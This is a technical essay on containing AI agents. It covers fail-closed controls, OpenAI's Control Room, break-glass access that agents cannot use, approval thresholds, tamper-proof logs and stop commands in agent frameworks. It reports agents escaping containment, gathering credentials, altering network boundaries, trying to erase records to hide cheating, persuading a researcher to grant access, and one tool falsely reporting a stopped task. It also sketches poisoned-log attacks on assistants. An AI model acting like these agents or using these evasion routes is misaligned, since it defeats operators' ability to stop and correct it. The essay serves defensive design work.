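The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a control on a laboratory's agents is down for two hours a year, and halting the agents costs $1 million an hour in lost work. Failing closed then costs $2 million a year. In general, if the control is down for t hours, halting costs c per hour, and E is the expected harm from leaving the agents unrestricted in those hours, failing open pays only when:

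E < t × c

Failing open makes sense here only if E, the expected harm, is under $2 million. To estimate E, suppose that agents make ten attempts a year at something the control would block, and that each would cost $50 million if it succeeded. If the attempts come at random times, the expected number during the two hours is 10 × 2 / 8,760, or about 0.0023. E is then about $114,000, far below the limit, so failing open looks like the better choice.

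That estimate is wrong if an agent can notice that the control is down, or bring it down, and make its attempt then. If there is a 10% chance each year that an agent does this and succeeds once, the expected harm is $5 million. Failing open saves money overall only if that chance is below 4%, and nobody can estimate a new model's behavior that precisely. The two hours of downtime could also increase, because an agent that benefits from outages has a reason to cause more of them.

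| Mode | What agents can do while the control is down | Cost per year in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Nothing that needs the control's approval | $2 million in lost work |
| Fail open | Anything the control would have blocked | $114,000 if attempts are random, $5 million if an agent has a 10% chance of exploiting an outage |
| Fail stale | Whatever they could do before it broke | Little lost work, plus the harm from any agent that responders try to cut off and can't |

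An agent that breaks a fail-closed control stops itself, so it usually gains nothing. An agent that wanted to disrupt the laboratory could still break the control and cost the laboratory $1 million an hour, but the loss would be limited and people would notice it at once.

The comparison can also favor failing open. If a chatbot only answers questions about train times and has no access to tools, the worst it could do in two hours without the control is probably less harmful than a two-hour shutdown. The case for failing closed depends on what the agent could access without the control.

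### OpenAI's Control Room

An ordinary stop command fails open, meaning that the job keeps running if the command is lost. In September 2026, an automatic shutdown failed, so about two and a half hours passed between a monitoring alert about an OpenAI agent and a manual stop, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

A job that needs continuing permission stops if the permission doesn't come. OpenAI has built this into a system for its research infrastructure, which it announced in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system as a central way to track models' workloads and stop them quickly.

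A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model under observation. Depending on how serious a problem looks, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped.

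The stop therefore works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into the job's own program, as the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) points out. This is an advantage for OpenAI, which has had 10,000 agents working together on a single mathematical problem, because it would be hard to be sure that every program involved would respond to a stop command.

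OpenAI says output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The delay comes from a cache that lets the engine reuse a recent permission without checking again. In effect, if the permission check breaks, the engine can keep producing output on the old permission for up to 35 seconds before it stops. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone, or the monitoring system, decides to stop the job. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms, a job could keep running for half an hour before that decision, and cutting the 35 seconds to zero would then make little difference.

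If Control Room fails, or someone disables or tampers with it, the engine refuses every request from jobs under this rule until the service returns. According to 凤凰网, the rule covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most capable ("frontier") models, and the company is extending it to other research. Models that serve the public run on a separate, more centralized system with its own emergency procedures.

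OpenAI's staff also use new models for real work before release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, treats this use as a separate stage with its own safeguards. 日本時事新聞 lists Control Room among the safeguards for the research stage, so Control Room may not cover staff use.

Halting a model's output also doesn't stop what the model has already started. Suppose an agent launches a program that copies files to an outside server, and Control Room stops the agent a minute later. The agent can't give any more instructions, but the program may keep copying. Stopping the program requires a sandbox or network block, or a command to the machine it runs on.

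### What isn't public about its recovery

OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail. That is a claim about resilience, the ability to hold out against a disruption. Google's guidance on reliable systems distinguishes resilience from recovery, the ability to fix a system after it breaks. A service can be very resilient and still be hard to repair when it does go down.

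The two news reports explain how Control Room stops jobs but not how engineers would repair it. 凤凰网 states only that the refusals last until the service is restored. To judge whether Control Room could cause a self-lockout, an outsider would need to know:

- whether engineers can log in to it when OpenAI's usual identity service is down
- whether a repair has to go through the same deployment pipeline and Kubernetes control plane as other software
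- whether anyone can let selected jobs run if the repair takes days, and who has to approve it
- whether the monitoring models need Control Room's permission to run

The last of these could matter a great deal because, if the monitoring models do need permission, a failure of Control Room would stop them too. Engineers would then lose a tool for finding programs that agents had already started.

None of this suggests that OpenAI overlooked the problem, because a company has good reasons not to publish how it would get into its most important safety system in an emergency.

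### Objections to failing closed

Halting can do harm. Barker's other example is software that regulates the oxygen in a deep-sea submersible. If it cuts off the supply whenever it encounters an error, the crew suffocates. An AI agent that runs a hospital's ventilation would pose the same problem, and one halted halfway through moving a customer database could leave the data fragmented.

This objection is correct about the equipment, but it doesn't justify keeping the agent running. The oxygen valve can stay at its last safe setting (a fail-stale response) while the control blocks new instructions from the agent. A database program can cancel an unfinished transfer. In each case, something simpler than the agent takes over, and designers have to build it beforehand. If nothing simpler can do the job, the agent can't be safely removed from the task, and people should reconsider giving it that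 task before they argue about failure modes.

Control Room covers a relatively easy case. A halted research job wastes time and expensive computing, but engineers can often resume it from a saved copy. Failing closed would be harder to justify for models that serve the public, because customers may depend on them for urgent work.

Letting a single service stop everything is also risky. In July 2025, OpenAI installed a faulty change on a control-plane cluster that mostly managed low-priority work but also managed some production models, according to the company's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). Requests to one model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search feature had many more errors for about 35 minutes. Engineers quickly rolled the change back. The cluster wasn't a safety control, but the incident shows that a central service can disrupt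 more than its main purpose suggests.

Engineers can reduce this risk by running several copies of the service, updating them one at a time, and assigning different groups of jobs to different copies so that one failure halts only some of the research. A bug shared by every copy would still halt all of it. In the invented example, a control that was down for 20 hours a year instead of two would cost $20 million, and someone would soon propose making it fail open. A laboratory that wants its control to fail closed therefore has to spend money making it reliable, or its own staff will press to weaken it.

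Failing closed also doesn't help if the service is running but an intruder controls it. An agent that took over Control Room could presumably approve its own jobs. Refusing requests after tampering is a sensible defense, but it works only if the system detects the tampering.

A control that refuses everyone when it breaks can block its own repair, because engineers may keep their repair tools behind it. This is the objection most relevant to self-lockouts. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a company-wide announcement in September 2012 set off a chain of failures in Google's internal password manager, which stores secrets that employees share. Recovery eventually required a power drill. Engineers who keep repair passwords in such a store can't get them if it locks everyone out.

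### Choosing the mode for each channel

That last objection rules out a control that fails closed for everyone, but it is much weaker if designers choose the failure mode separately for each channel. When the control breaks, it should block the agent's actions, while the operators' commands to stop the agent and repair the control shouldn't depend on the control at all.

When the check on repair commands breaks, operators need a different check that still works. The broken check should not fail open and accept any command, because an agent could then send one too. Similarly, when a building's badge system fails, the offices should stay locked, and the fire brigade should have its own key.

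| Channel | What should happen when the control breaks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's requests to models and tools | Refuse them | The agent may have caused the break |
| Agent's outbound traffic | Block it | Operators can't recall data that has left |
| Logs from the agent's machines | Keep recording, and store copies elsewhere | Responders need to know what happened |
| Operators' stop commands | Accept them through a separate path and login | The agent may still have programs running |
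| Operators' repair commands | Accept them through a separate path and login | Otherwise the control blocks its own repair |

Cloudflare's filtering program has an emergency shutoff that works when Cloudflare's management systems are down. Customers can normally disconnect all their devices from the filter through Cloudflare's dashboard, but that doesn't work during such an outage, which is when a customer may most need it. Customers can therefore also host an emergency signal on their own server. Each device checks the server every 60 seconds by default and disconnects within one or two checks of the signal changing. The customer has to give the server's IP address instead of its name, so the check doesn't need DNS.

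This signal restores employees' internet access, but the company loses its web filtering, its checks for leaked data and its record of their traffic. Cloudflare lets the program fail stale by default, and a person decides whether to open it, which seems right for office laptops.

A laboratory could use the same arrangement for the opposite purpose. Each machine that runs agents would regularly check a small server outside the research network and end the agents' programs if the server sent a stop signal. This would complement a system like Control Room, because it could stop programs that an agent had already started. It would also need maintenance. Cloudflare's customers have to renew the certificate that proves their server is genuine, and according to the guide, a misconfigured signal can leave all of a company's devices stuck.

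### When one credential serves both

Choosing a mode for each channel works only if the system can tell the channels apart. Suppose a laboratory's deployment pipeline and one of its coding agents log in with the same token, and the service that authorizes requests breaks. Refusing the token stops the agent but also blocks the engineers' repair, while accepting it lets through both the repair and anything the agent sends.

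Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential until early July 2026. A credential can also become shared by accident. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's GitHub token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a task. After that, the token no longer proved that the researcher was the one using it.

It is even harder to separate people's actions from agents' actions when staff work through an agent. According to 日本時事新聞, models that OpenAI's employees use internally can access the company's source code, Slack messages and infrastructure. An engineer might ask such a model to repair a broken control. Although the engineer is authorized, an agent would be making the repair, so a control that fails closed for agents should block it. The engineer then has to be able to make the repair by hand, but may be out of practice after months of relying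 on the agent, or may never have had a separate login for the job.

If operators learn only during an emergency that an agent shares their credential, refusing the credential is usually safer, because the agent loses access along with the operators. Accepting it would give the agent the operators' powers while the control isn't working. Refusal isn't safer if the agent holds a second credential that the system still accepts.

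It is much better to separate the credentials beforehand. The pipeline and the agent should each have their own, and operators should have an emergency credential that no agent ever uses. Even that isn't enough if the agent can read the file where the operators keep the emergency credential.

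## Emergency access that an agent cannot use

Break-glass access is an emergency way into a system that bypasses normal controls. It should work only under set conditions, and each use should be recorded. AWS's *Implement break-glass procedures* recommends it for emergencies such as the failure of a company's identity provider or the absence of key staff. Official guidance on break-glass access mostly concerns thieves, careless employees and dishonest insiders, so how it applies to a contained AI agent is largely an inference.

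Any break-glass path is an exemption from a control, made deliberately for an authorized use. An exemption becomes a bypass when someone it wasn't meant for can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out to the internet through a package service that the company had left reachable for legitimate work.

GCSB's *Privileged Access Management* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, separates privileged channels, which may bypass normal controls for a legitimate reason, from "unintended channels", which nobody needs and are a vulnerability. OpenAI's package service was built as a controlled channel and also became an unintended one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that agents get outside data through vetted gateways instead of direct web access. That is still good advice, but a gateway is also software that an agent can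 attack.

In one respect, operators' emergency access is easier to protect than the package service the agents needed for their work, because no contained agent needs emergency access.

### What the exemption has to depend on

The basic requirement follows from two premises:

1. An exemption for operators has to work while the control is engaged.
2. A contained agent may hold any credential and reach any service inside its boundary.
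3. Therefore, the exemption has to depend on something outside that boundary.

In symbols, let R be the set of things the exemption requires, such as a password, a network address or a colleague's approval. O is the set of things operators can supply while the control is engaged, and A is the set the agent can supply. The exemption does its job when:

R ⊆ O and R ⊄ A

Operators should be able to meet every requirement for using a break-glass path, and there should be at least one requirement that the agent can't meet. Each added requirement makes the path harder for the agent to use, but it can also make the path harder for operators to use, or even lock them out.

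Operators don't need an exemption from a control that expires on its own. If a network block ends after an hour unless someone renews it, operators who lock themselves out only have to wait. But the agent can wait too, and the operators may be unable to see or stop anything during that hour. This kind of block works better as a precaution after a weak alarm than as a way to contain an agent that has already broken out.

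The second premise is a worst case. A typical coding agent may hold only a token or two, but responders have to act before they know which credentials it has collected. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's secrets store and its cloud identity service. In its technical report, OpenAI advises assuming that models may "attempt to attack the control environment itself".

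The premise may even understate the risk, because it assumes that the boundary holds, and OpenAI's agents crossed theirs. A laboratory should so draw the boundary that it encloses everything an agent could plausibly reach after a partial escape, including services that share a network or a login with its sandbox.

The check must also be outside the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit the rule "admit only people with a hardware key" can let itself in without one. Microsoft ran into this problem with Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In the first design, code written by the agent ran on the same machine as the software that enforced its rules, so the agent could inspect that software and interfere with it. Microsoft has since moved the agent's code into a separate virtual machine.

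Requiring a physical object or presence in a particular place can be a good way to keep emergency access out of an agent's reach, since software can't pick up a key or walk into a room. Requiring a person's involvement can also work, but it is less secure because an agent may be able to send that person messages.

### Where the connection comes from

Emergency access can be limited to connections from a particular place. Google normally gives no one special access just for being on its internal network. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, makes an exception for emergencies. It recommends that break-glass access to such a network work only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical locks. An agent that copied the emergency password couldn't use it, because its connection wouldn't come from a panic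 room.

The panic room causes a lockout if nobody can get into it. A responder at home at 3 a.m. may need an hour to drive there, twice the time OpenAI allows for deciding whether a serious alarm is false. A second room near where other responders live would help. The door may also have a badge reader that depends on the broken network, which a mechanical lock would avoid. The room also needs out-of-band access, or the responders' own network block will cut it off.

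The computer used for emergency access matters too. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard* (2026), which applies to the department's own systems and its suppliers, requires dedicated workstations by default for the most powerful kinds of access. It also forbids managing a highly trusted system from a less trusted one. An engineer who opened the emergency console on a laptop that also runs an AI agent would probably break that rule. However, a dedicated workstation that nobody has used for months may have an expired certificate or lack a required update when an emergency comes.

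As a further safeguard, a firewall can let operators connect to the agent's machines and let those machines reply, but block any connection the machines try to open. The agent can then send data through the operators' channel only while an operator is connected. It may still be able to control what the replies contain, so the operators' computer should treat them as untrusted.

This works only if the agent can't change the firewall. In July, agents that had gained administrator access altered OpenAI's cloud network, which may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

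Operators can lock themselves out if their tools rely on outgoing connections. Many management programs run on each machine and regularly contact a central server for instructions. If the firewall blocks all outgoing connections, the machine never receives a stop order sent through that server. A stop signal that machines fetch from an outside server has the same problem and needs a narrow exception in the firewall. The exception is fairly safe if the request comes from the physical machine instead of the sandbox, goes to one fixed address, and contains nothing that the agent can write.

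### Keys that software can't copy

A password is text, so an agent can get it by reading a file that contains it. A hardware security key is a small device that keeps its secret inside and usually approves a login only when someone touches it. Microsoft recommends that companies using Entra ID, its identity service, keep at least two emergency accounts, with credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations. The accounts should use a different login method from administrators' everyday accounts, so that one failure doesn't disable both. GCSB also allows a password split into two halves, stored in separate safes.

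A hardware key doesn't help if the agent controls the computer that the key is plugged into, because the agent could wait for a genuine login and then use the open session. This is another reason to have a dedicated workstation.

People lose keys, forget the combinations of safes, and leave the company. Spare keys reduce the risk of a lockout but give a thief more places to look. If the keys are in safes at the office, responders also have to get into the office.

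A supplier can cause a lockout by adding a control that a customer's own exemption doesn't cover. On October 15, 2024, Microsoft began requiring a second proof of identity from everyone who logged in to its main administration sites. The security company NVISO (2024) warned that this included emergency accounts. If a company kept a long password in a safe and had exempted its emergency account from its own second login step, its staff could have opened the safe in an emergency and still failed to log in. Microsoft now tells companies to give emergency accounts a login method that meets the new requirement, and to exempt those accounts from any company policy that could block a login.

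A company could also give emergency access to a program instead of a person. In *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, Merill polled Entra users about this on LinkedIn and X, and the 817 votes showed no clear consensus. A program's identity doesn't depend on anyone's phone or hardware key, which helps when the phone network is down. But any software that obtains the program's secret may be able to use the identity, so this is a poor choice when the threat is an AI agent.

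### How many people should approve

Requiring approval from several people protects against one dishonest or deceived employee, and against an agent that has taken over one person's account. DWP requires at least two people for the most sensitive operating-system privileges. One option it suggests is to have a "gatekeeper" who can enable an operation but not perform it, and an "executor" who can perform it only once it is enabled.

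Suppose five people hold keys. In an emergency, each is unreachable with probability 20%. Each is compromised with probability 1%, meaning that an agent or intruder can approve in that person's name. All of this is independent. If the channel needs k approvals, operators are locked out when fewer than k people are reachable, and misuse is possible when at least k are compromised:

chance of lockout = sum over i from 0 to k − 1 of C(5, i) × 0.8^i × 0.2^(5 − i)

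chance of misuse = sum over i from k to 5 of C(5, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(5 − i)

Here C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of five. When two approvals are required, for example, a lockout happens if nobody is reachable (0.2^5 = 0.00032) or exactly one person is (5 × 0.8 × 0.2^4 = 0.0064), for a total probability of 0.67%.

| Approvals needed | Chance of lockout | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
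| One | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| Two | 0.67% | 0.098% |
| Three | 5.8% | 0.001% |

The second approval makes misuse 50 times less likely and keeps the risk of a lockout below 1%. The third makes misuse about another 100 times less likely, but locks operators out in roughly one emergency in 17. It adds 5.12 percentage points of lockout risk and removes only 0.097 points of misuse risk, so it is worth requiring only if misuse would do more than about 53 times as much harm as a lockout.

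The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society, had to void its 2025 online election because it could not decrypt the result. It had divided the decryption key among three trustees, and one of them lost their part, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude, according to its announcement, reposted on a mailing list as *When your security is too secure*. It has since decided to require only two. If each trustee is independently unavailable 20% of the time, that change reduces the chance of a lockout from 49% to 10%.

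Approval can also fail because there are no approvers. In Entra ID, administrators may have powers that stay inactive until someone approves their use. If a company hasn't chosen any approvers, the active administrators approve by default. But if no administrator is active, nobody can approve the first activation, and Microsoft warns that this effectively locks the company's administration. It recommends keeping the emergency accounts' powers permanently active.

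The figures in the table depend on independence, and one shared login service is enough to destroy it. Suppose all five people approve through the same service. The service is down in 5% of emergencies, and there is a 1% chance that an agent controls it and can approve in everyone's name. With two approvals, the chance of misuse rises from 0.098% to 1.1%:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00098 ≈ 0.011

The chance of a lockout rises from 0.67% to 5.6%. Requiring a third approval would now raise it to 10.5% but reduce misuse only to 1.0%, because an agent that controls the service can forge as many approvals as it needs.

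Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that layers of defense in general give robust protection if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Barrett and colleagues describe a less obvious connection between approvers, which is that in a large company they often all use the same centrally managed type of computer. An attacker who can break into one can probably break into several. Barrett and colleagues recommend also requiring confirmation on a different kind of device, such as a locked-down phone, though this makes the phone network another dependency.

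People aren't unreachable independently either. All five key-holders may be asleep, at the same company party, or customers of the same mobile network.

According to Google (2024), emergency access to its most critical services normally requires a second person's approval. During a lockout, though, one person may log in to a machine alone, using keys kept offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and Google records the whole session. Google accepts more risk from a single dishonest employee to reduce the risk of staying locked out. This tradeoff seems good for containing agents too, because obtaining an offline key is much harder for an agent than taking over an employee's account.

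### What a session can do and how long it lasts

A fixed list of permitted actions limits the damage if an agent gets into the emergency channel anyway. Google's staff usually work through "safe proxies", programs that carry out only certain commands. Harmless commands, such as listing how much computing power a service uses, can run immediately, while risky ones, such as deleting data, need another person's approval. An AI laboratory's emergency list might include ending a job, disconnecting a machine and copying its logs, but not reading stored secrets or creating accounts. It shouldn't include stopping the monitoring system, since an agent could use that command to hide.

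But the list locks operators out of any repair that isn't on it. Barrett and colleagues point out that a bad change can go wrong in countless ways, so prepared tools may not include the steps for undoing it. When Denis Germain's team repaired its staging cluster, a colleague had to add an unusual start-up setting to the API server, a step few people would have thought to put on a list.

Google lets staff run unlisted commands if another person approves them. Barrett and colleagues suggest further limits, such as allowing connections only to the relevant machines and using a computer with no internet access. Allowing unlisted commands keeps the channel flexible, but it relies on the approver understanding an unfamiliar command, possibly in the middle of the night. Approvers can be more confident about a small, specific action, so it makes sense to put as many likely repairs as possible on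 the list.

Expiry closes a session that someone has forgotten or that an agent has taken over. Google's temporary access typically lasts less than a day, which is long enough for most repairs, but Rogers's outage lasted 26 hours. Operators should be able to renew a session before it ends, or they may have to find approvers again partway through a repair.

Both Microsoft and GCSB advise against letting the emergency credential itself expire. An expired credential may leave no way in, which is worse than the inconvenience of a session that ends too early. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends replacing the credentials every 90 days and warns that a company that doesn't test them may discover during a crisis that they have expired.

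DWP's standard could lock staff out of emergency ("break-glass") accounts. It requires suspending any privileged account that nobody has used for four weeks, and an emergency account should normally be unused. The standard exempts break-glass accounts from automatic password changes but doesn't mention them in the rule on unused accounts. If staff tested such an account every 90 days, the longest interval Microsoft's guidance allows, the rule would suspend it after 28 days and leave it unusable for the other 62. DWP's process for granting exceptions would be a good way to exempt these accounts from the rule.

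### Records the agent can't change

Without reliable records, nobody can tell whether an exemption has become a bypass. GCSB warns that unregistered "backdoor" accounts can go undetected for months or years, and that people may use them to erase evidence of their actions. An agent might try the same, since OpenAI found that models involved in the July incident had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records of their work to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

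Records of emergency access should go to a separate system as events happen, and the agent's machine should not be able to delete them there. Google has recorded logins both on the target machine and on a central system that users pass through to reach it, so altering the machine's copy wouldn't be enough to hide a login. Microsoft recommends alerting other administrators whenever anyone uses an emergency account. For containment, an alert is more useful than a log because someone can still end the session.

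Even a complete record may be hard to interpret. If an operator opens a general command session, the login entry shows little about what they did next. A full transcript may be long and confusing, and Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many session-recording tools. Records are much clearer when operators are limited to a short list of specific commands. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that teams review each week's break-glass use together, but warn that reviewers can start approving it without scrutiny if emergency access becomes routine.

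A strict logging rule can lock operators out. If the channel opens only when it can write to the central log, it won't open while the log service is down, and the fault that took the service down may be the one the operators want to repair. A recorder in the panic room avoids this by storing the session locally, out of the agent's reach, and sending a copy to the central log later.

### When the operator has an AI assistant

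The boundary described so far separates the operator from the agent, but an operator's own AI assistant can undo that separation. Suppose an engineer enters the panic room, logs in with a hardware key and asks an assistant on the same computer to carry out the repair. The assistant then has the operator's emergency access without having to steal it.

A contained agent could then try to influence the assistant by leaving instructions in a log. If the engineer asks the assistant to read that log, it might follow them. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. This attack on an emergency channel is hypothetical, but Microsoft considers a "poisoned log line" one way Azure SRE Agent could be led into doing the wrong thing. A copy of the contained model might be an especially risky assistant. When investigators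 used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of the July attack, it often adopted the attacking agent's point of view.

An agent can also make a mistake without anyone deceiving it. Microsoft describes a run in which Azure SRE Agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its resources. The logging service became unavailable after the third check, but the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which the action had been safe. Missing logs and failed checks are common in an emergency, which makes this kind of mistake more likely.

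Microsoft has since separated its agent from its credentials. When one of the agent's tools needs to log in, it gets a placeholder, and a program outside the agent's virtual machine replaces the placeholder with a real credential. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination. This prevents the agent from collecting credentials for later use, but wouldn't stop it from misusing an operation it has permission to perform.

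Microsoft also requires that an agent never give its user more authority than the user already has. This works well when an ordinary employee asks a powerful agent for help, but it offers little protection in a break-glass session, where the user is an operator with emergency powers. DWP requires staff to link every AI agent to a named user and a unique ID, which helps investigators trace an action afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

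An assistant in an emergency therefore needs less authority than the operator it works for. The safest choice is to keep it off the emergency workstation, but this could slow the response considerably, since an analysis like Hugging Face's usually takes days without a model. A reasonable compromise is to give the assistant copies of the logs on another computer and let it suggest commands for the operator to read and type on the emergency workstation. The operator might still type a bad suggestion, but the fixed list and the second approver could catch it.

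### Persuading a person to open the channel

An agent that can't meet the requirements itself can ask someone who can. During an early test of Azure SRE Agent, the agent's temporary access to GitHub expired, so it prompted a researcher to complete a new login and saved the resulting credentials for later use. Microsoft attributes this to normal agent behavior, not an attack. An agent therefore doesn't need to be hostile or particularly manipulative to get a person to give it access, since a polite request in the middle of a task may be enough.

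Requiring several approvals protects less against persuasion than against stolen accounts, because an agent can send the same message to everyone. Suppose a message fools each of five key-holders with probability 10%. If their decisions are independent, the agent gets at least two approvals 8.1% of the time and at least three 0.86% of the time. The real figures could be higher, because a message that fools one engineer may well fool a colleague with the same training, and the second approver may be less careful after seeing that the first has agreed.

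Barrett and colleagues advise against building an approval system without first making sure that approvers can say no. An engineer may not want to refuse a manager, and an agent could exploit this by impersonating a manager. The chapter suggests letting approvers refer a suspicious request to a security team afterwards, but that may be too late if the request opens a channel to a contained agent.

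An AI system may also be able to imitate a manager's voice or face, so DWP doesn't accept voice or video recognition alone when someone remotely requests a privileged technical action. Staff must confirm the request through a second channel that cryptographically proves who sent it. If that channel is down, they must confirm it another way, such as by meeting in the panic room.

It would be sensible for operators never to open the channel solely in response to a message from a contained system. But an agent could also cause a real emergency, for example by overloading a service, and wait for operators to connect. The fixed list, the one-way connections and the alerts therefore have to keep working while the channel is open.

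### Whether to have an exemption at all

Some security specialists consider any exemption a weakness. KBI.Media's *Break Glass Accounts* describes emergency accounts as a kind of legitimate back door, though it says eliminating them is unrealistic. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts* calls them both a safeguard and a liability. The case for having no emergency path is stronger with a capable agent, which can search for one at any hour and pass what it finds to other agents.

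The opposing argument is that staff without an approved way in will improvise a worse one. According to Barrett and colleagues, if the normal tools can't repair a system, a company can either provide break-glass access or give people credentials directly, in a way that prevents proper auditing. An engineer who expects the second option may keep a private copy of an administrator's password in a notes file, where an agent might find it. Their chapter draws on Google's experience but doesn't measure how often people do this.

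A laboratory needs an exemption mainly for systems it has to repair in place. If it can cut the power to a machine and start a clean one elsewhere, it may not need a way to log in to the broken machine. Someone still has to be able to cut the power, but an agent that gained control of the switch could do little with it except turn machines off. A laboratory can't replace its only login service or its main firewall so easily, and those are the systems most likely to lock it out.

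Removing the official emergency path also leaves the unofficial ones in place. GCSB warns that most organizations have more privileged accounts than employees, sometimes two or three times as many, and that some of these accounts are unmanaged. A laboratory with 1,000 employees could have 3,000 privileged accounts, and an agent would need only one unmonitored account to get in.

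## Stopping, rolling back, deploying and resuming as separate powers

Emergency access often comes as a single account that can do everything. An agent that gets hold of the account has the same access, so it makes sense to split it according to what operators need to do. Besides observing, which doesn't change a system, they need four powers that do: stopping an agent, rolling a system back, deploying a change, and resuming work afterwards.

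A single exemption for stopping, rolling back, deploying and resuming will be too strict for stopping or too loose for deploying. If the exempt account needs three approvals because it can install new software, operators may not reach enough people in time to stop an agent. If it needs only one so that operators can stop an agent quickly, anyone who controls one approver's login can install any software. A separate stop command can need just one approval, because it can't install anything.

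### Stopping

Misuse of a stop command mainly reduces availability, because engineers can usually resume a halted job. A stop can therefore be easy to trigger, and it has to work within seconds or minutes because the agent may be copying data. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some automated oversight systems should also be able to trigger stops, since they can react faster than people. They propose circuit breakers that escalate from limiting how often particular agents can act to pausing all nonessential activity. Similarly, a laboratory might let any engineer stop a single job but require a senior responder to pause a whole research environment.

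Stopping the program that monitors an agent is an exception, and should need as much approval as a deployment.

Stopping can also leave work half finished. Suppose an agent is moving $500 between two accounts, and someone stops it after the withdrawal but before the deposit. Databases handle this with transactions, which are groups of steps that either all take effect or all get undone. The database logs each step before carrying it out, so it can reverse an unfinished group. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with operating systems and finds that agents have no equivalent of transactions. An agent's task may mix steps that software can reverse, such as writing a file, with steps it can't, such as sending an email.

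A short grace period before a forced stop is a partial remedy because it gives the database time to complete or cancel the transfer. If responders distrust the agent, they should give the grace period only to its tools.

Some stop commands don't stop the work. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents that run on a developer's computer. OpenAI's Codex CLI stopped the right task. Anthropic's Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the program kept running. Google's Gemini CLI could list background programs but had no tool for stopping them. Each agent produced the same result in all five of its runs. A false report of success is worse than a missing command, because a responder who trusts the report will move on to something else.

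In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found related gaps in six frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. Khan's main tests replaced the model with scripted steps, so any failure came from the framework. For example, an agent might ask permission to issue a refund and, in the same step, email the customer that the money is on its way. All five frameworks that can pause for approval would hold the refund but send the email, so a manager who then refused the refund would be too late to stop the email. Khan doesn't call this a bug, since the developers may have intended it, but operators would reasonably expect a pause to cover both actions.

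Cancelling failed in a different way. A tool often runs in its own thread, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the rest of the program. The framework reported that it had cancelled the run, but the tool then completed its action.

| Framework | Approval pause also holds parallel actions | Cancelling stops a running tool | Timeout stops a running tool | Resuming avoids repeating finished actions |
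|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | No | Some tools | No | No |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | No | Some tools | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | Some tools | Yes, or it refuses to set one | Yes |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | No | No | No result |
| LangGraph.js | No | No | No | No |

These tests show that the gaps exist, but not how often they matter. When real models drove the frameworks, the approval problem occurred in 215 of 1,200 test runs. It didn't occur on a more natural set of customer-service tasks, because the models made one change at a time. Khan also built a small separate program that checks every action and can block it before it takes effect. The program blocked every failure found in the tests and added about a millisecond per change, but it works only if no action can bypass it.

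### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Even a stop that works may not end everything the agent started. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case like the following. An agent reserves an item with an outside company and queues a message asking another program to complete the purchase. A responder cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end. All three steps succeed, but the other program still reads the message and buys the item.

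A reply confirming the cancellation wouldn't have proved that the work had stopped, because two common protocols, MCP (which connects agents to tools) and A2A (which connects agents to each other), treat cancellation as a request.

Zhu and Wang instead place a block at each service that would carry out the action, so that the service refuses anything that depends on the revoked authorization. The stop counts as complete only when every service has confirmed its block and every message between them is accounted for. If a service doesn't answer, the result remains "indeterminate" however long the responder waits. In their tests, a scheduled action still took effect after cancellation alone or revocation alone, but not when the service also had a block in place. The block can't undo anything the service accepted earlier.

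A stopped agent can also leave other agents running. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a case in which someone shuts down a supervising agent and its sub-agents continue "invisibly and ungoverned". They recommend a cap on the number of sub-agents and recursive shutdown, in which stopping an agent also stops every agent below it. Their version relies on the supervisor to send the stop command to its sub-agents, which is risky if the supervisor has crashed or responders distrust it. *L3M* (2026) describes a system that avoids this weakness. Software outside the agents approves each new sub-agent and records its permissions, and retiring an agent retires everything below it.

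Recursive shutdown can stop too much, because a sub-agent may also be working for someone else. Zhu and Wang would let that sub-agent continue under the other person's authorization alone. In an emergency, it is usually safer to stop it and restart it later, since the main harm is lost availability.

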